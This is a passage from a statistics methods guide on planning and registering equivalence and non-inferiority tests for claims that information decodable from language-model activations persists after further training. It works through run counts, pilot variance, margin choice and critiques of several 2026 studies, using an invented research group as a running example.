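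The closest precedent for δ = k × s was a proposal for biosimilars, which are near-copies of drugs made by living cells. Even the original drug varies from one batch, or lot, to the next. In September 2017, the FDA published draft guidance under which a company would test the most important quality measurements for equivalence, with a margin of 1.5 times the standard deviation across the original drug's lots. By the formula above, 17.1/1.5² is 7.6, so about eight lots of each product would give 80% power, however much a measurement varied between lots.

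The FDA (2018) withdrew the draft nine months later. Public comments had questioned the statistical methods and the number of lots that companies would need to sample, and the agency wanted to reconsider how an analysis should account for variation between lots. *FDA Withdraws Guidance on Biosimilar Analytical Studies* (Mezher, 2018) describes the withdrawal as a response to concerns from industry. The agency did not reject noise as a basis for margins, but the 1.5-standard-deviation rule never became final guidance, so researchers should not cite it as an established standard.

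### The error from an estimated margin

Another problem with noise-floor margins is that the true standard deviation is unknown. If the runs are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the true deviation after six runs extends from 0.62 to 2.45 times the estimate. At horizon 1 of the invented example, the estimate is 0.010, so the true deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.006 to 0.025, and twice the deviation anywhere from 0.012 to 0.049.

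Suppose the group wants to claim that the loss is less than twice the true deviation, and uses the pilot's 2s as the margin as if it were exact. Suppose also that the true loss is exactly twice the true deviation, so the claim is false and the non-inferiority test should support it only 5% of the time. If the pilot underestimates the deviation, the margin is too strict and the error rate falls, but by at most 5 percentage points. If the pilot overestimates it, the margin is too wide and the error rate can rise by far more and become very high, so the two kinds of mistake do not balance.

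The rate of false claims, averaged over many possible pilots, is about 11% with six fresh runs per arm and 18% with 20, assuming for simplicity that the confirmatory standard error is known. More fresh runs raise the rate because a precise test will reliably accept any loss below the margin, even when the margin is too wide. As the number of fresh runs increases, the rate approaches 42%, the probability that six pilot runs overestimate the standard deviation.

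These error rates apply only to the claim about retraining variation. If the group writes down 0.020 before collecting the fresh runs and claims only that the loss is below 0.020, the test keeps its usual 5% error rate, however the group arrived at that number. But the group then has to justify 0.020 as the limit without relying on the estimated deviation.

A group that wants to make the claim about retraining variation can base the margin on a lower confidence limit for the standard deviation. With six normally distributed runs, the one-sided 95% limit is 0.67 times the estimate, which reduces the margin at horizon 1 from 0.020 to 0.013. If the estimate were correct, this smaller margin would more than double the number of runs needed. For planning the number of runs, an upper limit is the cautious choice. The American rule for highly variable drugs handles the problem more directly by calculating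 one confidence bound that combines the uncertainty in the difference with the uncertainty in the variability.

All these figures assume that results are normally distributed across runs, but real distributions can be far from normal. Knopov and Shvai examined 1,000 small image classifiers that differed only in their seeds. Most had similar accuracy, but a minority did much worse, and the worst was 0.08 below the median. A short pilot can miss this part of the spread altogether. Ten runs would include none of the worst 5% of seeds about 60% of the time, and six would include none about 74% of the time.

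### Substance first, then noise

It is better to base the margin on how much loss would matter, and to use noise only as a reason to make it smaller. In the invented example, twice the retraining deviation (2s) is about 0.020, 0.024 and 0.030 at horizons 1, 2 and 4, which is below the group's margin at each. If the group also wanted to claim that any loss was within 2s, it could use these values as its margins, or somewhat smaller ones to allow for the uncertainty in s. At horizon 8, the margin would stay at 0.0067 although 2s is six times as large. The group claims only that most of the advantage survives, so it keeps its original margins.

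The pilot deviation is also the best guide to whether a margin can be tested. Dividing the group's margins by s gives 5.8, 4.2, 2.2 and 0.33 for the four horizons. The number of runs needed is proportional to the inverse square of this ratio, so the first three tests look feasible, but the equivalence formula gives about 150 runs per arm for horizon 8. Before dropping that horizon, the group can try to reduce measurement noise by averaging probe fits or adding test prompts, and then run another pilot. This will help little if the deviation comes mainly from the training seed.

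Some benchmarks may be too noisy to test a reasonable margin in practice. On RTE, Knopov and Shvai estimate that showing equivalence within 0.01 would take 636 runs per method, and even a margin of 0.05 would take 27. A test with a practical number of runs would need a margin about as large as the spread between seeds.

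## How many runs the test needs

A true claim of persistence can easily fail its test if the experiment has too few runs. The number needed depends on the margin, how much scores vary, the true loss and how often the researcher wants the test to succeed. It also depends on whether the claim needs new training runs.

### One pair of models or a training procedure

A company that has fine-tuned a single model may only want to know whether that model still represents a property. Its claim is about one fixed pair of models, the original and the fine-tuned one. The random variation comes from the test items, so the company needs enough items but no further runs.

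Singh calculated how many items are needed to compare the accuracy of an original model and a compressed one. The number depends mainly on how often exactly one of the two models gets an item right. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, this typically happened on 14% of items, and Singh calculated that 2,164 items are enough to show equivalence within 2 percentage points with 80% power. Treating the two models' answers as independent would raise the number to 7,727.

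The lower figure is right for a non-inferiority test but too low for TOST. Both of TOST's tests have to succeed, which would happen only about 60% of the time with 2,164 items, even if the models were equally accurate. TOST would need about 3,000.

The items must also be independent of one another. *Emergent Misalignment* collected several answers to each prompt, so its unit is usually the cluster of answers to the same prompt. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that for one measurement, counting every row of data separately would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

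A claim about a training procedure must be tested across multiple training runs. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives the general rule that the unit of analysis is the level at which the experimental conditions are independently redrawn. For example, a million data packets from one simulated network are repeated observations of a single unit.

Singh's experiment with two compression methods, GPTQ and AWQ, shows why more test items cannot replace repeated runs. Both methods use a small sample of text to decide how to compress a model. Singh compared them with five random samples, on eight combinations of model and benchmark. In five of the eight combinations, which method scored higher depended on the sample. A large test set could therefore show which of two compressed models was better without showing which method was better.

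The research group in the invented example wants to make a claim about a training recipe, so it needs runs.

### Why more prompts cannot replace more runs

When each run has its own test items, the variance of an average over n runs is (σ² + v)/n, where σ² is the variance between runs and v is the item noise. Adding more prompts reduces v but not σ².

Medical researchers face the same problem when they randomise whole clinics instead of patients. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* multiplies the required number of patients by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per clinic and ρ is the correlation between patients at the same clinic. For runs and prompts, this gives

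effective number of observations = (n × m) / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

A hypothetical study with 12 runs, 1,000 prompts per run and ρ = 0.01 has 12,000 scores, which carry about as much information as 1,090 independent scores. Using ten times as many prompts per run would raise this effective number only to about 1,190, and no number of prompts could raise it above 1,200. Doubling the number of runs instead would raise it to about 2,180.

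In Knopov and Shvai's comparison of two ways to train image classifiers, item noise was about 14% of the estimated variance. Even unlimited test images would have reduced the number of runs needed by only about one in twelve.

Item noise can matter much more in other experiments. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained the same type of image classifier 60,000 times at each of several training lengths. After long training, the standard deviation of test accuracy was 0.15 percentage points, about what we would expect if every run made its errors independently. Jordan estimated that the variance in true accuracy was only a twentieth of the variance in test-set accuracy, so a larger test set would have removed most of the spread.

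After short training, the standard deviation was 0.56 points, but independent errors alone would have produced only 0.22. Most of the variance therefore came from real differences between the models. Jordan also found real differences when training was unstable and when the test data came from a different distribution than the training data.

A researcher can check which case a probing study resembles by splitting the test prompts into random halves, as Jordan did with test images. If the runs that score well on one half do no better than average on the other, most of the spread between runs is noise from the particular prompts chosen, and adding prompts would reduce it.

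Most studies test every run on the same prompts. A prompt that is hard for one run is often hard for the others, and this shared difficulty cancels when the researcher subtracts one arm's mean from the other's. The observed variance between scores already includes any item noise that still affects the comparison, so the researcher must not add v to it. Knopov and Shvai calculate that wrongly adding v on the sentiment task SST-2 would raise the requirement from 5 runs per method to 20. The 5 runs support a claim only about the prompts tested.

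If each run has its own prompts, the observed variance of the runs' scores also includes v. Either way, this is the variance to use for planning, written τ² below.

### From the margin to the number of runs

With n runs in each arm, the standard error of the difference between their means is

SE = √(2τ²/n)

Write z with a subscript for a quantile of the standard normal distribution, so z₁₋α is 1.645 when α, the permitted error rate, is 0.05. If SE is known, TOST succeeds when the observed difference is more than z₁₋α × SE inside both margins. When the true difference is zero, the probability of this is

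power = 2Φ(δ/SE − z₁₋α) − 1

To get a target power of π, δ/SE has to be at least z₁₋α + z₍₁₊π₎/₂. Substituting the expression for SE gives Knopov and Shvai's formula:

n ≥ 2τ²(z₁₋α + z₍₁₊π₎/₂)² / δ²

For 80% power, this is the 17.1 × τ²/δ² used earlier for noise-floor margins.

A non-inferiority test has only one margin to clear. If the true loss is L, its power is Φ((δ − L)/SE − z₁₋α), so

n ≥ 2τ²(z₁₋α + z_π)² / (δ − L)²

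For 80% power, a non-inferiority test needs 12.4 × τ²/(δ − L)² runs. If there is no true loss, this is about 28% fewer than TOST needs.

*Through the looking glass*, a primer on non-inferiority trials, notes that researchers usually plan for a true difference of zero. That assumption is optimistic for a study of persistence, because further training may well do some harm. A true loss of half the margin would quadruple the number of runs needed. If the true loss equals the margin, no number of runs is enough, because the claim is false.

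Knopov and Shvai estimated that their two-run comparison needed 12 runs per method for 80% power. This estimate assumes that the methods are identical. If the observed difference of 0.0056 were real, 12 runs per method would have given only 36% power, and reaching 80% would have taken about 42.

These counts include a correction for estimating SE from the data, which replaces the normal distribution with a t distribution and usually adds a run or two. Even the corrected formula is unreliable for very small experiments. In simulations with three runs per method, the power it predicted ranged from 17 percentage points too low to 5 too high. Knopov and Shvai therefore advise using five runs whenever the formula gives fewer.

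For paired runs, the variance of the differences within pairs replaces 2τ². Pairing can save many runs if both members of a pair start from the same model, but sharing only a seed may not help. In two comparisons of small image classifiers, Knopov and Shvai found that the accuracies of networks with the same seed were slightly negatively correlated. Matched pairs would have required 36 and 28 runs in total, compared with 28 and 20 for independent runs.

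### When the variance comes from a small pilot

The formula requires τ², which a small pilot estimates badly. Knopov and Shvai's figure of 12 runs per method is based on only four runs, and a 95% interval for their variance would give a range from 4 to about 430.

Knopov and Shvai tested how much this matters on the 1,000 small CIFAR-10 classifiers described earlier. These differ only in their seeds, so any two groups drawn from them have a true difference of zero. In each of 5,000 trials, they drew a pilot of five runs per method, used its variance in the formula, and tested equivalence on the recommended number of fresh runs. The target power was 80%.

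| Variance used in the formula | Runs per method, margin 0.0173 | Success rate | Runs per method, margin 0.01 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 networks | 12 | 79% | 33 | 80% |
| Pilot estimate | 9 (median) | 66% | 24 (median) | 60% |
| Upper 80% bound from the pilot | 14 (median) | 80% | 39 (median) | 78% |

Two-thirds of the pilots led to an experiment that was too small, for two reasons. Variance estimates from small samples have a skewed distribution and fall below the true value more than half the time. With normally distributed scores, this alone reduced power to about 70%. Short pilots also often missed the minority of networks with unusually low accuracy.

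The upper bound in the last row follows a rule that the statistician R. H. Browne proposed in 1995. Whitehead, Julious and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating the sample size for a pilot randomised trial*, give the formula:

upper bound = k × s² / χ²

where s² is the pilot variance, k is its degrees of freedom and χ² is the 20th percentile of the chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom. Five runs in each of two arms give k = 8 and χ² = 4.59, so the planned variance is 1.74 times the estimate.

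Browne's rule aims to give at least the intended power in 80% of studies, so average power should exceed the target. In Knopov and Shvai's simulations with normally distributed scores, average power was 88% to 89%. With the real networks, it was only about the target, because the rule's upper bound on the variance was at least as large as the true variance in 61% of pilots instead of 80%.

The rule also required about 50% more runs. Including the pilot, the average total rose from 34 to 50 at the wider margin and from 77 to 121 at the narrower one. *Sample size requirements to estimate key design parameters* likewise reports that 80% of medical trials planned this way are larger than necessary, by up to 50% after a small pilot. Risking an oversized experiment is still usually better than running one with only a 60% chance of confirming a true claim.

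### Heavy tails and rare failures

The 1,000 accuracies were skewed and heavy-tailed, with more very low scores than in a normal distribution. This mainly reduced the test's power. When Knopov and Shvai set the true difference equal to the margin, the test still produced a false finding of equivalence in at most 5.5% of trials.

Rare, complete failures are more dangerous. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied ten pretraining runs at each of five model sizes. Two of the ten runs at the largest size, 410 million weights, had sudden jumps in training error and ended with unusually low accuracy. The study found no such outliers at the other sizes.

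Runs may even split into two groups. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) randomly reset the last layers of a small language model and retrained it, 80 times for each of several mixtures of training data. When MMLU questions made up a tenth of the mixture, some runs scored near zero because they never learned the answer format, while the rest did at least as well as guessing. The two groups also appeared when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy, so the split did not come from marking answers right or wrong.

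An invented case shows what this could do to a non-inferiority test. Suppose training on the new task destroys the information at horizon 4 in 20% of runs and does no harm in the others. A failed run loses the entire advantage of 0.18, so the mean loss is 0.036. This exceeds the margin of 0.0335, so the claim of persistence is false. But five treated runs would include no failures 33% of the time, and the test would then almost always pass. Overall, it would wrongly pass about 30% of the time instead of 5%. With 12 treated runs, it would wrongly pass about 7% of the time.

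If none of 12 runs fails, the result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval. Researchers should therefore publish every run's score and report the number of failures separately. If they drop the failed runs, their claim applies only to training runs that succeed.

### Run counts for the invented example

The group's pilot consisted of six control runs, so its variance estimates have 5 degrees of freedom, and Browne's rule multiplies them by 2.13. At horizon 4, the standard deviation of 0.015 becomes 0.022 and the variance 0.00048. The group wants 80% power even if the true loss is 0.010, so

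n = 12.4 × 0.00048 / (0.0335 − 0.010)² = 10.8

The t correction raises this to 12 runs per arm. The count depends heavily on both precautions, as the table shows.

| Variance used at horizon 4 | No true loss | True loss of 0.010 | True loss of 0.020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot estimate | 5 (raised from 4) | 6 | 17 |
| Upper 80% bound | 7 | 12 | 34 |

At horizons 1 and 2, the formula gives fewer than five runs even with both precautions. Every run provides a score at each horizon, so the 12 runs per arm planned for horizon 4 are also enough for horizons 1 and 2. The chance of passing at all three horizons requires a separate calculation.

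Horizon 8 would need about 110 runs per arm even if there were no true loss and the pilot estimate were accurate. With the upper bound, it would need about 235. With only 12 runs per arm, the test would have about a 20% chance of success when nothing had been lost. A group that can do only 24 confirmatory runs therefore cannot sensibly include horizon 8 in its claim.

To be cautious, the group raised the standard deviation at horizon 4 from 0.015 to 0.022. For a noise-floor margin, the cautious choice would instead be a lower limit of about 0.010.

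The pilot contains no treated runs, so the plan also assumes that both arms vary equally. If the treated arm's standard deviation were 1.5 times the control arm's, the group would need 19 runs per arm instead of 12.

The group could check this by adding six treated runs to the pilot. If the pooled standard deviation were still 0.015, the extra degrees of freedom would lower Browne's multiplier to 1.62 and the requirement to 9 runs per arm. The confirmatory test would then need six fewer runs, so the total number of runs would stay the same. But the group would get an early look at the loss, so it should write down its margins before adding the pilot runs.

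### Why pilot runs stay out of the final test

Reusing the pilot runs in the final test saves training new ones, but it makes the combined variance estimate too low on average, because the pilot's variance helped determine how many runs the group added. When the pilot variance happens to be low, the group adds few runs, so the pilot has more weight in the combined estimate than when its variance is high and the group adds many. *Estimation after blinded sample size reassessment* (Posch, Klinglmueller and colleagues, 2016) shows this bias for clinical trials that change their size partway through.

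An estimate that is too low can make the test pass too easily. ICH's 2025 draft guideline on adaptive trials warns that using ordinary methods after such a change may raise the rate of false positives in a non-inferiority trial with a continuous outcome. Posch and colleagues describe the increase found in earlier research as minor and limited to small trials. But a study with a dozen runs per arm is small, and the invented group also used its pilot to set the margins. If it reused those runs in the test, the margins would depend on some of the same data as the test results.

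Researchers can reuse pilot data safely, but they have to show that their chosen method keeps the error rate at 5%. Leaving the pilot data out of the test is simpler. In the invented example, that means training 30 runs in total and testing the claim on 24 of them.

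## Fixing the margin before the results

The invented group should put its chosen margins and number of runs on record before training any confirmatory runs, because the test's 5% error rate holds only if the margins do not depend on the results.

### A margin that always passes

A non-inferiority test succeeds when the upper end of the 90% interval, D + t* × SE, is below δ. Anyone who chooses δ after seeing the interval can set it just above that upper end and succeed every time. *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (Campbell and Gustafson, 2020) describes the same problem for a two-sided test. If the interval runs from −0.2 to 0.5, a margin of 0.51 guarantees a finding of equivalence.

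Suppose training on the new task lowers the mean AUC at horizon 4 from 0.74 to 0.59, barely above the baseline of 0.56. With 12 runs per arm and a standard deviation of 0.015, the standard error is 0.0061, so the upper end of the confidence interval for the drop would be about 0.16. A group that chose a margin of 0.17 after seeing this result could report a successful non-inferiority test for a representation that had lost most of its advantage over the baseline.

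In Campbell and Gustafson's simulations, the error rate depends on how closely the margin follows the data. When the true difference is as large as the margin, the test passes 5% of the time if the margin is independent of the data, and every time if the confidence interval fully determines the margin.

A less blatant adjustment can be nearly as harmful. Suppose the true loss at horizon 4 is exactly 0.0335, so the group's claim is false. If the group switches to a margin of 0.05 whenever the first test fails, it will report persistence about 83% of the time, instead of 5% with the first test alone. Its effective margin is 0.05 from the start, because that is the largest loss it is willing to accept.

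### Shrinking and widening a margin

European drug regulators addressed this in 2001, in advice that Campbell and Gustafson quote. In the regulators' example, a company planned to show that the ratio of two formulations' blood levels was between 0.80 and 1.25, and found a 90% confidence interval of 0.90 to 1.15. The company may claim this narrower range, and would still pass if the requirement tightened to 15% either way. But if the interval had been 0.75 to 1.20, the company could not widen its limits to 25%, because it would obviously be choosing them to fit the data.

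Campbell and Gustafson worry that this rule rewards researchers for registering the widest margin they can and shrinking it later. Shrinking the margin does not raise the error rate, but it doesn't justify registering one that was too lenient. Readers should ask whether they would have accepted the registered margin if the result had only just passed.

Regulators have sometimes rejected a registered margin after a trial succeeded. Two trials compared the blood thinner ximelagatran with warfarin, using a registered margin of 2 percentage points in the rate of strokes and other clots. Both trials met the margin, but FDA advisers judged it too generous. The agency refused approval because of this and concerns about liver damage.

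The FDA has also accepted a margin that nobody registered. The maker of Afrezza, an inhaled insulin, tried and failed to show that it worked better than another diabetes treatment. An FDA reviewer then concluded that it was non-inferior, using a margin of 0.4 percentage points on HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar. The upper limit of the interval was 0.3. Using that margin was reasonable because it was already standard for insulins, so nobody had chosen it to suit the trial.

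Campbell and Gustafson conclude that a margin must be independent of the data, and that registering it is one way to guarantee this. For probes it is usually the only convincing way, because the field has no standard margin. Campbell and Gustafson also recommend that someone without a stake in the result set the margin. A research group could ask a colleague outside the project, or submit its plan to a journal whose reviewers assess the margin before the study starts.

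### If someone repeated the experiment

A researcher might try to avoid choosing a single margin by registering a long list of them and claiming the narrowest one that passes. The statistician Tie-Hua Ng considered this procedure in 2003, and Campbell and Gustafson discuss the argument. The procedure keeps its 5% error rate because the claims are nested, so a loss below 0.02 is also below 0.03. The claim is false only if the test passes at a margin no larger than the true loss, which happens at most 5% of the time.

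Ng's objection was that the finding would often fail to replicate. With a very fine list of margins, the narrowest one that passes is practically the upper limit of the interval. If the standard error is known, that limit is D₁ + 1.645 × SE, where D₁ is the observed loss. An identical second experiment passes at the same margin only if

D₂ + 1.645 × SE < D₁ + 1.645 × SE

which means D₂ < D₁. The two experiments are identical, so the chance of this is one half. For an 80% chance, the researcher would have to quote a margin 1.19 standard errors above the first upper limit.

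This is a good reason not to present the narrowest passing margin as if the study had been designed to test it. But a failed replication here wouldn't show that the first claim was false, because the second experiment would only give a slightly higher upper limit, and the true loss could easily be below both limits.

### The case for reporting a bound instead

The upper confidence limit that Koobs and Koning would report instead of a test result, written δ̂ here, is the smallest margin that the data support. It comes with the guarantee

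Pr(L < δ̂) ≥ 1 − α

where L is the true loss and α is an error rate fixed in advance, such as 5%. In a non-inferiority study, δ̂ is the upper end of the 90% interval. This is almost exactly the margin that Campbell and Gustafson call pathological.

Both sides are correct, but they describe different probabilities. Campbell and Gustafson consider only the experiments in which the true loss is at least δ̂, and observe that the test passes in all of them. Koobs and Koning observe that such experiments make up at most 5% of all experiments.

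Koobs and Koning mainly argue that δ̂ is more useful to someone who has to make a decision. Suppose the harm from any given decision never falls as the loss grows. The true harm can then exceed the harm at a loss of δ̂ only if the true loss is above δ̂, which happens at most 5% of the time. This guarantee covers every decision, including one made after seeing the data. For example, if a monitor starts with an AUC of 0.95 and δ̂ is 0.02, the normal model used earlier limits the harm to about 9 extra missed requests per 100. If we knew only that the monitor had passed at a margin of 0.05, the limit would be 20.

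They therefore think it is irrelevant whether a test of δ̂ has a meaningful error rate, because nobody needs to run that test. They advise regulators to stop requiring fixed-margin tests for decisions that don't depend on a single value. In an article for a general audience, Koobs and Koning add that if an application has no natural margin, no expert or convention can create one.

Even so, a bound alone does not justify the word "persists". In the example where AUC falls to 0.59, it would be correct and informative to report that losses above 0.16 are excluded, but wrong to say that the representation persists. A group that can't defend a margin should report the bound and leave out "persists".

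### Choosing the confidence level afterwards

The guarantee on δ̂ also requires α to be fixed in advance. A researcher can calculate a curve of bounds, one for every α, with looser bounds at stricter levels. Koobs and Koning point out that choosing the most attractive combination of bound and confidence from this curve breaks the guarantee.

To see why, suppose a group wants to exclude a loss of 0.02, and the true loss is exactly 0.02. The group tries error rates of 10%, 5% and 1%, and reports the strictest one at which the test excludes 0.02. It will report "1%" in 1% of experiments, "5%" in another 4% and "10%" in another 5%, and will be wrong each time. Dividing each frequency by the error rate reported with it gives

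0.01/0.01 + 0.04/0.05 + 0.05/0.10 = 2.3

This sum would be 1 if the group had fixed a single level in advance, so its errors are 2.3 times as frequent as its reports imply. If the group could choose any level, the sum would be infinite.

Koobs and Koning's repair uses e-values. An e-value is a nonnegative number, calculated from the data, that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true, so a large e-value is evidence against the null. An ordinary test at the 5% level is equivalent to an e-value that equals 20 when the test rejects and 0 when it doesn't, since 5% of 20 is 1. Other e-values can take values in between.

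The researcher calculates an e-value for each possible margin and defines the bound at level α as the smallest margin whose e-value is at least 1/α. If a reported bound is too low, the e-value for the true loss is also at least 1/α. That e-value averages at most 1, so the sum calculated above cannot exceed 1, even if the researcher chose α after looking at the whole curve.

The price is a looser bound. For a normally distributed estimate with a known standard error, one suitable e-value is

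e(δ) = exp(k × (δ − D)/SE − k²/2)

where the researcher fixes k in advance. It compares how well the data fit a loss k standard errors below δ with how well they fit a loss of δ. At the 5% level the best choice is k = 2.45, which puts the bound 2.45 standard errors above the observed loss instead of 1.645. The table assumes an invented result at horizon 4, an observed loss of 0.010 with a standard error of 0.0061.

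| Error rate | Ordinary bound (rate fixed in advance) | E-value bound (rate chosen at any time) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.018 | 0.023 |
| 5% | 0.020 | 0.025 |
| 1% | 0.024 | 0.029 |

Using the e-value would require about 75% more runs to exclude a given loss at the 5% level with 80% power. For the group's plan at horizon 4, that means about 19 runs per arm instead of 11, before the small-sample correction.

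The guarantee limits errors only on average over all the levels a researcher might report, so reports labelled "5%" may be wrong more than 5% of the time.

In return, researchers can easily combine e-values, multiplying those from independent studies and averaging those from several analyses of the same runs, such as probes at different layers. Koobs and Koning also give versions that remain valid when researchers keep adding data and stop whenever they like. A laboratory that can't commit to a number of runs may still prefer e-values for this reason. The invented group has one claim and a fixed number of runs, so an ordinary test at a registered margin suits it better.

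### How three papers from 2026 handled their margins

Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, added a margin after a reviewer suggested one. They studied language models that can call tools, such as a program that filters job candidates. They added a vector to a model's activations, which made it propose more or fewer harmful calls. They estimated this vector using labels from either the model's own responses or a compressed copy's, and compared the effects.

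The planned analysis found no significant difference between the two vectors, but Bonás and colleagues state that this does not establish equivalence. They tested for equivalence within the reviewer's margin of ±7 percentage points on the five comparisons where both vectors had been applied. They used 98% intervals to allow for five claims, and all five passed. They labelled the analysis exploratory because they had already seen the main results and nobody had independently shown that 7 points was negligible.

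That caution was justified, as a comparison of the margin with the effects themselves shows.

| Model and aim | Effect, model's own labels | Effect, compressed copy's labels | 7 points as a share of the first effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, more harmful calls | +76.5 | +78.2 | 9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fewer | −26.5 | −25.1 | 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, more | +19.7 | +17.9 | 36% |
| Ministral-3-8B, more | +6.3 | +6.9 | 112% |
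| Ministral-3-8B, fewer | −6.0 | −5.6 | 116% |

For Ministral, a vector with no effect would have been within 7 points of the original. In the planned analysis, which used stricter intervals, the widest of the five intervals reached −7.01. Readers cannot tell whether that influenced the choice of 7 as the margin.

For each null result, *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* reports an exclusion bound, the smallest margin that would contain the 90% interval. In one experiment, giving the old and new versions of a grading model the same facts changed the gap between their scores by 0.060 standard deviations, and the data excluded changes of 0.143 or more. In another experiment the bound was 0.427, and the paper treats that result as inconclusive because no one could defend calling so large an effect negligible. That judgment is sensible, but it relies on an unwritten margin somewhere below 0.427, which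 the authors could have registered in advance.

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many small subnetworks. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) compared five ways of choosing these subnetworks and reported equivalence results at several margins. They compared the models on cross-entropy, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Five of the ten pairs were equivalent at a margin of 0.02, and all ten were equivalent at 0.03 and 0.05.

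Showing all three verdicts helps readers see how much depends on the margin. But the main claim of equivalence uses a margin of 0.03, and the 90% interval for the most different pair was −0.030 to −0.017, which touches the boundary. Ternovtsii and Bilak justify 0.03 by comparing it with the variation between their own seeds and with the gap to another design in the same study. That makes it hard to show that the margin was independent of the results.

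Their intervals also come from resampling batches of test text, not training runs. Each design had three seeds, and a Welch interval calculated from the published scores for the same pair runs from about −0.025 to −0.001. This supports equivalence at a margin of 0.03 but again not at 0.02.

### What to register

A registration should let a stranger carry out the analysis and reach the same verdict. The table shows what the invented group might write.

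| Item | Entry in the invented example |
|---|---|
| Margin and its reason | 0.058, 0.050 and 0.0335 at horizons 1, 2 and 4. "Persists" means that most of the advantage remains, so training may cost at most 20% of it. |
| Formula and pilot data | 20% of the lower 95% limit on the advantage, from six control runs. The scores of all six runs and the baseline classifier are attached. |
| Layer and probe | One named layer, chosen on separate prompts. A logistic regression refitted in every run, with all settings listed. |
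| Horizons and their order | 1, then 2, then 4. Horizon 8 is exploratory. |
| Run count | 12 new runs per arm, with their seeds listed. The group will not add runs after seeing results. |
| Exclusions | The group replaces a run only if the hardware fails before anyone has fitted a probe. A run that trains badly still counts. |
| Test | One-sided, at the 0.05 level, using the Welch form. |
| Verdicts | Persistence if the 90% interval is entirely below the margin. Too large a loss if the 95% interval is entirely above it. Otherwise inconclusive. |

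The last row matters because a group that hoped for persistence may be tempted to call an inconclusive result "broadly consistent" with it. The exclusion rule is needed because someone who has seen the scores can easily find something odd about the worst run and use it as a reason to drop that run.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* is a good example of how to document an analysis plan. It froze each of its six stages before generating that stage's results, by publishing a digital fingerprint of the settings, prompts and analysis code that would change if any file were later edited. It also logged 17 amendments and listed every test with its status and outcome, including the failures. One exploratory effect of 0.214 standard deviations looked convincing until a registered replication found −0.082. The list includes both results, and without it readers might have seen only the first.

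### How the pilot can leak into the result

Registering the plan does not help if information from the confirmatory data has already influenced it. The simplest way this can happen is by reusing pilot runs in the final test, which the group avoids by doing new training runs.

Choosing the layer after seeing the results is a less obvious way to raise the false-positive rate. Suppose a group tests for persistence at ten layers in the confirmatory runs and reports the one with the smallest loss. If the true loss equals the margin at every layer and the errors are independent, at least one layer will pass 40% of the time. In practice, errors tend to be correlated across layers, so the rate would be lower, but still above 5%.

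Choosing the layer can also distort the margin, even when a group properly does so in the pilot. The layer with the highest pilot score got there partly by luck, so its measured advantage is too high, which makes any margin based on it too wide. With ten equally good layers and independent errors, the margin at horizon 4 would be about 0.002 too wide on average. At horizon 8 it would be 0.0025 too wide, more than a third of the 0.0067 that the group calculated. The group can avoid this by choosing the layer on some pilot runs and measuring the advantage on others.

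Bonás and colleagues used different prompts for each of these steps: 35 scenarios to estimate the vectors, 16 to choose the layer, 17 to choose the strength of the intervention, and the remaining 40 to measure the effects. They kept closely related requests in the same set. However, they acknowledge that the 40 test scenarios had appeared in earlier screening, and that they had inspected earlier results on them before settling the strengths for the largest model, so they don't describe the final evaluation as an independent replication.

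Separate data also have to be informative. One Qwen model produced only 2 harmful responses among the 2,560 used to choose its layer, both from the same group of related requests. A probe's accuracy on those responses is weak evidence of which layer is best.

### When a registered margin is wrong

If a group discovers a mistake in its margin before anyone has seen confirmatory results, it can correct the margin, record the date and the reason, and carry on.

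If the group has to correct the margin after seeing the results, it should report the verdict at the registered margin first and at the corrected margin second. Suppose it learns that its text-only classifier at horizon 4 was badly trained, and that a better one reaches 0.60 instead of 0.56. The advantage is then 0.14, and the same formula gives a margin of 0.0255 instead of 0.0335. In the invented result above, the upper limit on the loss was about 0.02, so the claim also passes at the stricter margin. If the upper limit had been 0.030, the group would have to withdraw the claim that 80% of the advantage survived, even though the registered test had passed.

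Corrections that widen the margin need more suspicion. Suppose the upper limit was 0.040, so the test failed, and the group then found that an error had inflated its baseline and that the margin should have been 0.0455. The correction may be sound, but a group has more reason to look for mistakes after a failed test than after a successful one, so the mistakes it finds will tend to be ones that help it pass. The group should report that the registered test failed and that the data exclude losses above 0.040, then test the corrected margin on fresh runs.

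## Measuring decodability at several horizons

The invented group will test three horizons. Each test compares a point on the control arm's decodability curve with the matching point on the treated arm's curve. The comparison is fair only if training is the sole difference between the two points. This is hard to arrange because the baseline, the sample and the text can change with the horizon or the model.

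### Building a curve

For each point on the curve, a researcher reads the activation at a chosen position in a text and trains a probe to predict some property of what comes h steps later.

The researcher first has to decide what counts as a step. Xu and colleagues counted tokens, which is easy to automate, but eight tokens may be half a sentence in one text and a whole calculation in another. In one of their tasks, a model had to work out whether a digit occurred an even or odd number of times. A probe gave the correct final answer a probability of 0.51 after the model had counted the next-to-last digit, and 0.97 after it had counted the last. A curve averaged over token distances would blur this jump. Jung and colleagues instead counted story events, using a language model to mark the main events in each story and label each one as a change within a character, between characters or in the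 story's world.

Even a sensible unit for the horizon can mix different cases. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) studied a small model, Gemma-2-2B, as it wrote short programs. They looked for internal features that promoted a later token, and checked whether suppressing them removed that token and changed the ones leading up to it. They found one such feature promoting a token eight positions ahead. But the model often selected a token only when it reached that position, and it could switch between planning ahead and selecting on the spot from one token to the next. An average at horizon 8 therefore combines positions where there is something to decode with positions where there is nothing. Reading activations only at positions chosen in advance for a reason, such as the ends of events, helps with this.

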